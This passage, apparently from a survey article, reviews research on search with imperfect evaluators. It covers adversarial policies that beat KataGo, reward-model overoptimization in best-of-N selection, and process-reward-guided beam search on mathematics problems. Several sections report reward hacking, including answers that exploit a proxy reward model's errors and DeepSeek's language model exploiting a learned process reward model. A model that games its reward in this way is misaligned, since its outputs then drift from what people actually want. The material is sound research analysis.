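KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the gap between them could be due to chance. The decline from 97.3% is too large to be explained that way.

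The adversary's win rate could fall even if search doesn't help KataGo evaluate these positions. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves by assuming that KataGo doesn't search, which becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more, without evaluating them any better. To rule out these explanations, Wang and colleagues had a Go expert pick ten positions from games KataGo lost, each its last chance to win, and ran KataGo on them with different amounts of search.

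| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 (as in the original games) | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More search repaired many of the mistakes, though not always steadily. In one position KataGo found a winning move at 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to a winning move at 250,000. These games were played against an early version of the adversary, which had trained against searches of at most 256 visits. In five positions taken from games that KataGo had lost to the adversary at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

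The later adversary had learned to set longer traps. Against the weaker search, KataGo's last chance to save itself came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. Against ten million visits the average was 8.4, a statistically significant difference. This resembles Berliner's horizon effect, except that here the opponent pushes the loss beyond the search horizon. The adversary can easily add moves to the trap, while KataGo needs many more visits to search to the end of it.

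KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, then changes its estimate abruptly, often one move before the capture. Until then, a line in which KataGo rescues the ring and a line in which it plays elsewhere both look completely won, so the search does not favour defending until it reaches the capture.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The first two defences worked well against the attacks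 used in training, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| One year of training on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
| About 17 months of the same training | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

A different adversary played the games in the second row, so that row does not show that longer training made KataGo weaker. In the three rows with two figures, sixteen times as much search lowered the adversary's win rate, but the rate fell below 40% only in the first of them.

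Search was much more effective against some other attacks. One adversary beat the nine-round version of KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suggest judging a program by how quickly its results improve as it uses more computation per move, compared with how quickly they improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. All the defended programs improved more slowly against the strongest adversaries than against their own copies, so extra search helped less against a trained attacker than in ordinary play.

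The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the root of the problem, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause. When KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge the rings in the same way, so neither tries to exploit the mistake and the network rarely trains on games in which it is punished. The type of network may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers fell for the ring attack less often than a purely convolutional one. But the combined network had learned only from human games, so the result doesn't show how vulnerable it would be after self-play.

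## What happens when a reward model picks the best of many complete answers?

Best-of-N is a search of depth one, since the program chooses only once, among finished answers. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) treats it as step-level beam search without branching. Because there is only one choice, if the chosen answers get worse as N grows, the cause cannot be greater depth or a long series of choices.

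Cobbe and colleagues saw the decline early, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a verifier to predict whether a written solution reaches the right answer, then used it to pick among many solutions to each school mathematics problem. According to Dalal and colleagues, this improved accuracy as much as making the language model 30 times bigger. But accuracy peaked at several hundred solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe's group suspected that a wider search was finding more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They could measure the drop in accuracy because they had an answer key, which doesn't exist for most of what people ask language models.

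### A large reward model in place of human judges

Reward models usually learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking them against people at every value of N, the number of answers to choose from, would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They called its score the gold score and treated it as the truth.

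Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, which covered a broad range of instructions. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. In best-of-N, they picked answers by a small model's score, the proxy score, and tracked how the gold score changed.

They plotted the results against a measure of how far selection moves the output away from what the language model normally writes. To derive it, rank all possible answers by proxy score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of N answers falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the winner's density at u is Nu^(N−1). A single answer has density 1 everywhere. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is the average of ln(Nu^(N−1)) over the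 winners. Since ln u averages −1/N among them, this comes to

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The distance is 0.64 for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. It depends only on N, so it is the same for a good reward model as for a useless one.

Writing d for the square root of this distance, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value of d, which is four times the KL distance. If a reward model's gold score peaks at N = 64, for example, the formula gives the following gains.

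| Answers compared | KL distance | Gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 69% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 87% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 40% |
| 890,000 | 12.70 | 0% |

The gain takes far more answers to fall than to rise, because the distance grows with the logarithm of N. Using 15 times as many answers as the peak requires loses only 13% of the gain. A study that stops at N = 100 could easily miss the decline.

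Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. That makes the formula more convincing than if they had fitted it to all the data.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores peaked higher and later. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

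The size of the language model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote better answers to begin with than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that the safe number of candidates depends mostly on the evaluator.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift, because independent, normally distributed scoring errors would not produce a peak. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

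One of their examples also shows the limits of the design. The question asks what is full of holes but still holds water.

| Answers compared | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

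The proxy ranks the tornado above the sponge, which is the kind of failure the study was designed to measure. But the gold model gives its highest score to the pothole, and most people would surely choose the sponge. The gold scores for this one question also fall and then rise again, whereas the smooth curve shows averages over many questions. The experiment shows how far a small reward model departs from a large one when the small one is used to pick answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the large model and what people want.

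### Does the true score have to peak?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that best-of-N must behave in one of a few simple ways. Their argument uses the same percentiles. Let r(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the proxy score. The average true quality of the winner is then

f(N) = ∫ r(u) N u^(N−1) du.

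Khalaf and colleagues' theorem assumes that true quality has an upper and a lower limit and that no two answers share a proxy score. Under these assumptions, as N grows, the quality f(N) always improves, always declines, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They call the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows for a reward model that never does any harm.

The theorem is also too strong. Suppose answers in the bottom half of the proxy scale are wrong, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are right, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are wrong, and the top 0.01% are right. This example meets all the stated conditions, but as the number of answers grows, the winner's chance of being right changes direction twice, rising, then falling, then rising again.

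| Answers compared | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 500 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

The proof goes wrong by applying a result about fixed functions to a function that itself changes with N. A weaker version does hold. If r is smooth, integrating by parts gives the slope of f as

f′(N) = ∫ r′(u)(−ln u) u^N du.

Here N appears only in u^N, so the result applies. As N grows, the winner's average quality therefore switches between rising and falling no more often than r does. If true quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls beyond it, the winner's average quality can have at most one peak. It is reasonable to guess that many reward models fit this rise-and-fall pattern, but each one has to be checked.

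In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately reversed the relationship between proxy and true score among the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers, so the decline in true score was built in. Their second experiment was closer to practice. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on the judgements of a larger one that had learned from human preferences, then ran best-of-N on 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. With some of the small models, the gold score rose and then fell as N grew. If a proxy disagrees with the gold score throughout, it is best to make no selection. These models were tiny, and some learned from data in which a quarter of the labels were deliberately noisy, so the results are weak evidence of how often a good reward model would fail.

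### A ceiling set by false positives

The theorem doesn't cover evaluators that only pass or fail an answer, because many answers then share the same score. Programs that write code often use this kind of evaluator, generating drafts until one passes a set of unit tests, which run the code on a few inputs and check the outputs. In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued that such a program's accuracy has a ceiling if the tests sometimes accept wrong code.

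The ceiling on a problem is the share of passing drafts that are correct. For the earlier pass/fail verifier, which passes 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling depends heavily on how good the language model is.

| Drafts that are correct | Accuracy with unlimited drafts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

On this problem, a model that is right 5% of the time can never exceed 32%, however many drafts it writes, while a stronger model might be right 40% of the time on its first attempt. This was one of Stroebl and colleagues' main arguments against trying to replace a strong model with many attempts by a weak one. With better tests that passed only 1% of wrong drafts, the weaker model's ceiling would rise to 83%. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), whom Dalal and colleagues cite, report a similar ceiling on best-of-N when the false positives come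 from a process reward model.

Even with a pass/fail test, trying more drafts can do harm if submitting a wrong answer is worse than submitting none. Suppose the model can solve half the problems, with half its drafts correct on those, and can't solve the rest. The tests are the same as above, and the program submits nothing if no draft passes.

| Drafts tried | Solvable problems, correct | Solvable problems, wrong | Impossible problems, wrong |
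|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 79% | 9% | 27% |
| 5 | 87% | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 88% |

Between 5 and 20 drafts, the program gains very little on the solvable problems but submits a wrong answer to most of the impossible ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, the best limit is three drafts. At 20, the program does worse than if it had submitted nothing. Accuracy alone would not show this decline, because it never falls as the limit rises.

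### Does accuracy still fall with newer reward models?

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions for each mathematics problem. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sampled answer, kept growing as they drew more samples, but the accuracy of the answers picked by reward models levelled off after several hundred. The reward models didn't select the correct answers reliably enough to benefit from the extra samples.

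In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found clear declines. They used a 3-billion-parameter language model and compared up to 512 answers per question on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems). Their main reward model was an open one from 2023.

| Test | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
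| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The figures in the middle column are slightly inflated because each is the best of several noisy results, but the margins of error are only about one point. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell with two newer reward models of about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, so the age of the reward models alone doesn't explain the problem.

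Yu and colleagues looked at how the reward model ranked individual answers. On one question, the answer it ranked first out of 1,000 was a long, tidy, step-by-step solution that used the same symbol for two different quantities, got the wrong result and didn't give it in the requested format. On another, it ranked a short, correct solution in the requested format 976th out of 1,000.

The second difference makes the measured decline harder to interpret. If the reward model prefers answers that break the format, and the automatic grader can't find the result in them, some of the decline may be in following instructions and not in mathematics. An accuracy of 11.5% on MATH-500 is very low for this language model, which also suggests that the grader rejected some correct solutions. The decline on GSM8K is easier to trust because accuracy there started high.

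Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias returned to Gao's design with newer and larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the best achievable gain depends on the number of human-style comparisons a reward model learns from, a relationship Gao and colleagues had been unable to express as a formula.

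Their theory puts two limits on the gain in true quality. Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation s. If selection shifts the output distribution by a KL distance of K, the gain is at most s√(2K), even with a perfect evaluator. For N = 1,000 the limit is 3.44s, slightly above the expected gain of 3.24s with a perfect evaluator.

The other limit comes from the training data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a share p of those answers is relevant to the question at hand, the program is effectively choosing among 2pM answers that it knows something about. The gain is then at most

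s√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Once K is larger than about ln(pM), the data sets the tighter limit on the possible gain, and comparing more candidates cannot raise that limit. Aouad and colleagues warn that going further risks over-optimization. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gain, so it predicts that the possible gain levels off but doesn't show that further selection will do harm.

To test the role of data, the researchers trained reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and ran best-of-N on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score at any N. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in ln M accounted for 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the result for √(ln M). For the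 two larger proxies, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M when the training labels contained no noise.

Either way, extra data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. It's also unclear exactly what produced the gain in the experiment, because Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest training set covered two questions and the largest 1,000, so a reward model may have learned as much from the variety of questions as from the number of comparisons.

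None of these studies asked people to judge the answers that best-of-N selected. Cobbe et al., Brown et al. and Yu et al. checked answers against a key, while Gao et al., Khalaf et al. and Aouad et al. relied on a second reward model, which can miss errors it shares with the first. If both models overrate long answers, for example, the second model's gold score may keep rising after people would have started to prefer shorter ones.

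The proxies in the 2025 and 2026 experiments were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Gao's results suggest that performance with a larger reward model would peak at a larger N, possibly one too large to run in practice. That could explain why performance levels off in some studies and falls in others, but so could differences in the tests, the graders and the language models. Running reward models of several sizes on the same answers, with N in the tens of thousands and an answer key that allows for differences in format, would help separate these explanations.

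## Does scoring each reasoning step improve on sampling whole answers?

Best-of-N finishes every draft, even one that goes wrong in its first line. A search that scores every step can drop such a draft early and use the effort on one that is still right. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the language model gets each step right 80% of the time. Only 11% of its drafts are right throughout, so a set of eight contains a correct one about 60% of the time. If the program instead writes eight candidates for each step and a perfect evaluator picks a correct one, it writes the same amount of text and almost always succeeds.

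Real PRMs make mistakes, and beam search cannot recover a partial solution it has dropped. Experimental results differ on whether the gain from scoring each step outweighs this loss, partly because the experiments control for different things and measure success differently.

### Gains at small budgets and losses at large ones

Snell and colleagues ran the first detailed comparison in 2024, using a Google language model called PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition mathematics problems. They began with a PRM trained on a public set of human step labels, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors. The labelled solutions came from GPT-4, and the researchers suspected that PaLM's solutions were too different from them, so they made their own labels by having PaLM continue from each step.

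With few samples, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew toward 256 samples, where beam search often did worse than best-of-N. To find where the losses came from, Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often PaLM solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew from 4 to 256 samples, while best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

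Snell and colleagues argue that guidance helps more on hard problems because PaLM rarely solves them unaided. On easy problems, they think the PRM is already mostly right, and further search only amplifies the irrelevant features it has learned to reward. Both methods choose a final answer by adding up the scores of solutions that agree, which may also matter. Best-of-N samples its solutions independently, so on an easy problem the correct answer gets most of the total score even if the PRM overrates a few wrong solutions. In beam search, many of the surviving solutions share their early steps, so one overrated opening can lead to many solutions that add to the score of the same wrong answer.

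At high budgets, beam search sometimes returned solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content. Other solutions were only one or two steps long.

Lookahead rollouts of one or three steps generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Snell and colleagues give two explanations: the rollouts use up computation, and lookahead, as the most powerful of the searches, exploits the PRM's errors the most. The first seems more likely, because lookahead considers fewer candidates on the same budget, and picking the best of fewer scores inflates the winning score less. Comparing search with and without lookahead on the same number of candidates would directly test whether looking ahead improves the individual choices.

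Snell and colleagues also tried choosing the search method according to a problem's difficulty. With 16 samples, this nearly matched best-of-N with 64. But they used 2,048 samples per problem to estimate the difficulty and didn't count these in the comparison. The approach would save computation overall only if estimating difficulty took much less of it.

### Discarding every viable prefix

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found a larger reversal. They tested two language models with 7 billion parameters, using a PRM that judges whether each step is correct and an outcome-supervised value model that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Their beam search tried eight continuations of every partial solution it kept. They compared its finished solutions with the same number of independently sampled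 solutions, measuring coverage, not the accuracy of a single chosen answer.

With one finished solution per problem, PRM-guided search beat sampling whole answers by more than 20 points on GSM8K. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. Search guided by the value model trailed by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH at 32 solutions. The PRM was trained on a public dataset with noisy and missing labels, and the researchers suspect this made it the weaker evaluator.

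The search writes eight candidate steps for every one it keeps, so it generates about eight times as much text as independent sampling for the same number of finished solutions. Some of its early lead therefore comes from generating more text. Its later deficit is more striking because it trailed despite this advantage.

Coverage also puts any search that prunes at a disadvantage, because pruning narrows the range of approaches that independent solutions would explore. It counts a problem as solved even if 31 of its 32 solutions are wrong and nobody can tell which one is right. Suppose independent sampling covers 90% of problems and an evaluator picks out a correct solution for 70% of those, for an accuracy of 63%. If a pruned search covers only 75% of problems but its surviving solutions mostly agree on the right answer, the evaluator might succeed on 90% of the covered problems, for an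 accuracy of 67.5%. Yu, Li and Wang acknowledge that coverage is only an upper limit on accuracy. The two are equal when a reliable check can identify the correct solution, as in formal theorem proving.

Their results therefore don't establish that the search gives worse final answers, but they do show how it fails. The researchers completed every candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted it as a viable prefix if any completion reached the right answer. They then examined failed searches that had used the value model to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. In 77% to 89% of these searches, depending on the language model and the test, the search had at some point discarded all its viable prefixes. In the rest, the language model had failed to write a viable next step.

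These labels are approximate, because if the language model succeeds from a prefix only 1% of the time, all 16 completions from it will fail 85% of the time. But the split is lopsided enough that the evaluator was probably the main bottleneck.

Giving the evaluator more candidates to choose from, while still keeping only eight partial solutions, did not improve coverage and sometimes reduced it. The researchers also tested the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had a viable one available, but the evaluator kept a viable one only slightly more often, and in some settings less often. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, since extra candidates include more overrated ones competing for the same few places.

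At 32 solutions, the value model's deficit grew from 3 points on the easiest MATH problems to 24 on the hardest, and to 33 when its training left out the hardest level. With a single finished solution, Yu, Li and Wang found the largest gains at intermediate levels, such as 23 points at the second of five levels compared with 7 at the fifth. This is similar to Snell's finding that search helps most on fairly hard problems. The results at 32 solutions seem to contradict that finding, but the difference may come mostly from the measure. Independent sampling gains a lot of coverage on hard problems from occasional lucky solutions, which a program that must submit one answer would often fail to pick.

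### Search against best-of-8 on 23 sets of problems

Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single submitted answer. They used one language model, Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion parameters, and the PRM its developers built for it. The table gives averages over 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Text written, relative to best-of-8 | Final answer reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 1 | 98% |
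| Majority vote among eight | 71.4% | 1 | 98% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.6 | 97% |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 | 98% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 | 53% |

Beam search and MCTS generated more text than best-of-8, but neither differed significantly from it in accuracy. At least one of the eight sampled answers was correct 79.8% of the time, about 7 points more often than the answer the PRM picked. Beam search that kept only one partial solution did no better with 20 candidates per step (71.2%) than with 6 (71.6%), although it generated more than three times as much text.

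One set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions accounts for MCTS's lower average. MCTS scored 31.7% on it, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. On the other 22 sets, MCTS averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%. Dropping a set after seeing its result isn't a fair test, but MCTS was evidently about as accurate as best-of-8 on most of the problems.

Greedy best-first search failed mainly because it often didn't finish. It always extends the highest-scored partial solution, whatever its length. If short partial solutions tend to score well because they have had little chance to go wrong, the search will keep returning to them. Beam search avoids this problem by comparing only candidates with the same number of steps.

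Beam search may also help on very hard problems in a way the averages don't show. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, beam search solved nine and best-of-8 solved five. Only seven of the 30 had a correct answer among the eight samples, so beam search must have solved at least two problems that none of the samples did. But a difference of four problems could easily be due to chance, and on a larger set of olympiad problems best-of-8 scored higher, 48.4% to 46.1%.

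### Early scores carry the least information

Cinquin and colleagues then checked how well the PRM's scores correlated with whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on problems unlike those in the two sets used to train the PRM.

Beam search therefore uses the least informative scores to make its first choices, which it can't undo. Best-of-8 worked best when it used only the last step's score. The MCTS in this experiment also relied on late scores, because it averaged the PRM's scores for finished solutions.

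Cinquin and colleagues see the weaker early scores as a sign that the PRM's training failed to identify which early steps deserved credit. That may be part of the reason, but any evaluator's scores would be somewhat weaker early on, because an early step does not settle the outcome. Suppose half of all openings lead the language model to a correct answer 60% of the time and the other half 80%. An evaluator that knew these rates exactly would have a correlation of only 0.22 with the outcome.

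A program can judge a partial solution better by completing it first. Yu, Li and Wang tested this by completing each candidate once and having the value model score the finished solution instead of the prefix. The search then kept a viable prefix about 2 to 6 percentage points more often. Since the number of candidates stayed the same, this is evidence that looking ahead improves individual choices and that Snell's lookahead search did worse because of the extra computation it required.

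Waiting longer to score also wastes computation on drafts that have already gone wrong. Chen and colleagues varied the number of steps between scores to find a compromise. With a small PRM and the same Qwen model that Cinquin used, scoring every three steps reached a peak accuracy about 4 points higher on MATH-500 than scoring every step. It also matched the best accuracy of scoring every step with about a quarter of the computation. With a weaker, general-purpose model of 3 billion parameters, scoring every step worked best on MATH-500, presumably because that model made more mistakes between checks.

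Frequent scoring may also be wasteful because the scores change little between steps. With one PRM that Chen and colleagues examined, more than half of the changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. If competing continuations score this close together, small errors can determine which one the search keeps.

### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A PRM trained to recognise mistakes can give a perfect score to a step that makes no progress. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such a PRM with a second evaluator that predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer. They built the second by retraining part of the first on the results of ten continuations from each prefix. The language model was Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, and beam search kept five partial solutions with five candidates for each. The weighted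 vote in the table is the same kind Snell and colleagues used with best-of-N.

| Problems | One sample | Weighted vote, 25 samples | Beam search, step correctness | Beam search, predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6% | 80.5% | 77.4% | 80.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6% | 43.6% | 38.5% | 43.8% |
| ScienceQA | 56.0% | 67.0% | 44.8% | 64.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1% | 49.8% | 31.1% | 49.9% |
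| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 44.2% | 56.2% | 38.0% | 55.0% |

On the last three sets, beam search with step-correctness scores did worse than taking the language model's first answer, even though it generated about 34 times as much text on average. With predicted outcomes as scores, the same search did about as well as the weighted vote. Both evaluators had trained only on mathematics, so unfamiliar subjects can't fully explain the poor result with step-correctness scores. Dalal and colleagues had similarly found that the benefit of beam search could depend on whether a PRM or perplexity supplied the scores, but here both evaluators started from the same PRM.

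One of the failures shows how this can happen. A problem defines a sequence in which each term is twice the previous one plus 1, then raises 2 to the power of each term and subtracts 1. It asks how many of the resulting numbers, counting from the first, can all be prime. The answer is two, and proving it takes an argument about divisibility. Beam search instead listed the sequence past its twentieth term. These steps were correct but did not help solve the problem, yet the PRM gave nearly all of them a score of 1.000. In a successful solution, four steps of real argument scored between 0.90 and 0.99. Because this beam search ranks partial solutions by the product of their step scores, the proof would score 0.79, while the list would stay close to 1. The repetitive endings that Snell and colleagues saw may have had a similar cause.

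Fadeeva and colleagues also varied the budget on 100 problems from each of three sets, from one partial solution with one candidate up to eight with eight. As the budget grew, beam search stayed competitive on MATH, which resembles the PRM's training data, but got worse on the other two sets. With step-correctness scores, the decline began at around five partial solutions on OlympiadBench and three on ScienceQA. These turning points are uncertain with only 100 problems per set, but the full ScienceQA results leave little doubt that the search hurt performance there.

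Their own method uses both evaluators and chooses each step at random, with higher-scored candidates more likely to be accepted. It builds several solutions separately and takes a majority vote. At its best setting it averaged 63.1% over the five sets, compared with 59.4% for the weighted vote, while generating nearly the same amount of text. So step scores can improve on sampling whole answers, though the gain depended on how strongly the scores influenced the choice. At the weakest of the four settings, the method averaged 59.5%, almost the same as the weighted vote.

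Counting only the generated text also understates the compute used for scoring, because this PRM was several times larger than the language model. At a similar compute budget, sampling more answers without an evaluator worked better. A plain majority vote among 25 answers averaged 56.2% with about 45 trillion operations per problem, while a PRM-weighted vote among five answers averaged 54.5% with 52 trillion.

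### Newer PRMs

Better evaluators make step-level search more accurate. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM, ThinkPRM, to write out a check of each step before scoring it. They used 1,000 written checks, which covered about 8,000 steps. In beam search on 100 MATH-500 problems, ThinkPRM's accuracy was about 5 points higher than that of a conventional PRM with the same underlying model and about 712,000 labelled steps. With 16 partial solutions, it also beat the best ready-made PRM they tried by more than 7 points. Averaging four separate checks for each score added a further 5 points or more.

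ThinkPRM also did better than the conventional PRM outside mathematics when picking among complete answers. On 86 graduate-level physics questions, accuracy with the conventional PRM dropped substantially when the number of answers reached 32, and ThinkPRM was 8 points ahead. That gap is only about seven questions, but ThinkPRM also led by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems.

Khalifa and colleagues compared different evaluators under the same search method. They ran beam search with one language model and best-of-N with others, so we can't tell from their results whether ThinkPRM makes beam search better than best-of-N. Beam search with ThinkPRM also takes a lot of compute, because ThinkPRM writes a long check for every score and beam search needs a score for every candidate at every step.

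### Comparing the experiments

The four studies that directly compare step-level search with sampling whole answers differ in almost every respect.

| Study | Language model | Evaluator | Budget comparison | Measure | Step-level search compared with whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* | PRM trained on PaLM's own continuations | Equal samples, up to 256 | Accuracy | Better at small budgets, often worse at large ones |
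| Yu, Li and Wang | Two 7-billion-parameter models | PRM or value model | Equal finished solutions, up to 32 | Coverage | Better at 1, worse at 32 |
| Cinquin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Qwen's PRM | Search wrote 2.6 to 11 times as much | Accuracy | Beam search and MCTS not significantly different |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | Qwen's PRM, or outcome predictor built from it | Roughly similar amounts of text | Accuracy | Much worse with step correctness, about equal with predicted outcomes |

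The last two studies are the easiest to compare because they used the same PRM with two sizes of the same language model. On MATH, beam search trailed whole-answer selection by 1.4 points with the larger model and, under step-correctness scores, by 3.1 with the smaller one. On OlympiadBench, the gaps were 2.3 and 5.1 points. The studies sampled different numbers of whole answers, so model size may not explain why the gaps differ. But in both studies, scoring each step did slightly worse than scoring whole answers, even on problems like those the PRM had trained on.

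The models in these comparisons have at most 7 billion parameters, except PaLM 2-S*, whose size Google has not published. Today's leading models are far stronger. Chen's results suggest that strong models need less frequent guidance, so scoring each step might help them less, but none of these experiments tested that.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had related problems when it tried to use PRMs and MCTS in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model that reasons at length before it answers, lists both among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling would not scale. They also found that using a learned PRM leads the language model to exploit the PRM's errors, and that retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more resources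 and complicates training.

DeepSeek wanted to use MCTS in a training cycle like AlphaZero's, but text offers vastly more possible continuations than chess. The researchers limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, which put it at risk of settling on mediocre solutions. The cycle also needed a value model accurate enough to guide every step, and they found one difficult to train. For reasoning tasks, they turned to rewards from simple rules, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct.

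This is weaker evidence against using step scores on a finished model. DeepSeek's researchers accepted that a PRM can help rank complete answers or guide a search, but concluded that in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. They also thought that MCTS with a value model trained in advance could improve a finished model's answers, but they could not get the model to improve repeatedly through its own searches.

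## How do scoring errors build up over a long chain of steps?

Best-of-N chooses only once, but beam search chooses after every step. Once beam search has dropped every viable prefix, it can't reach a correct answer, even if the remaining steps are scored accurately.

If each round of selection has a 2% chance of dropping the last viable prefix, the probability that the search still has a viable prefix after 40 rounds is 0.98^40, or about 45%.

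| Risk per round | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 40 rounds | Survives 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |

An evaluator that makes the right choice 98% of the time might look good when tested on single steps, yet it would ruin more than half of all 40-step searches. Scoring only every fourth step would reduce the number of scoring rounds to ten, and 82% of searches would survive if the risk per round stayed at 2%. That risk might rise, because the language model would take more steps between rounds and have more chances to make a mistake.

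### Errors that persist from step to step

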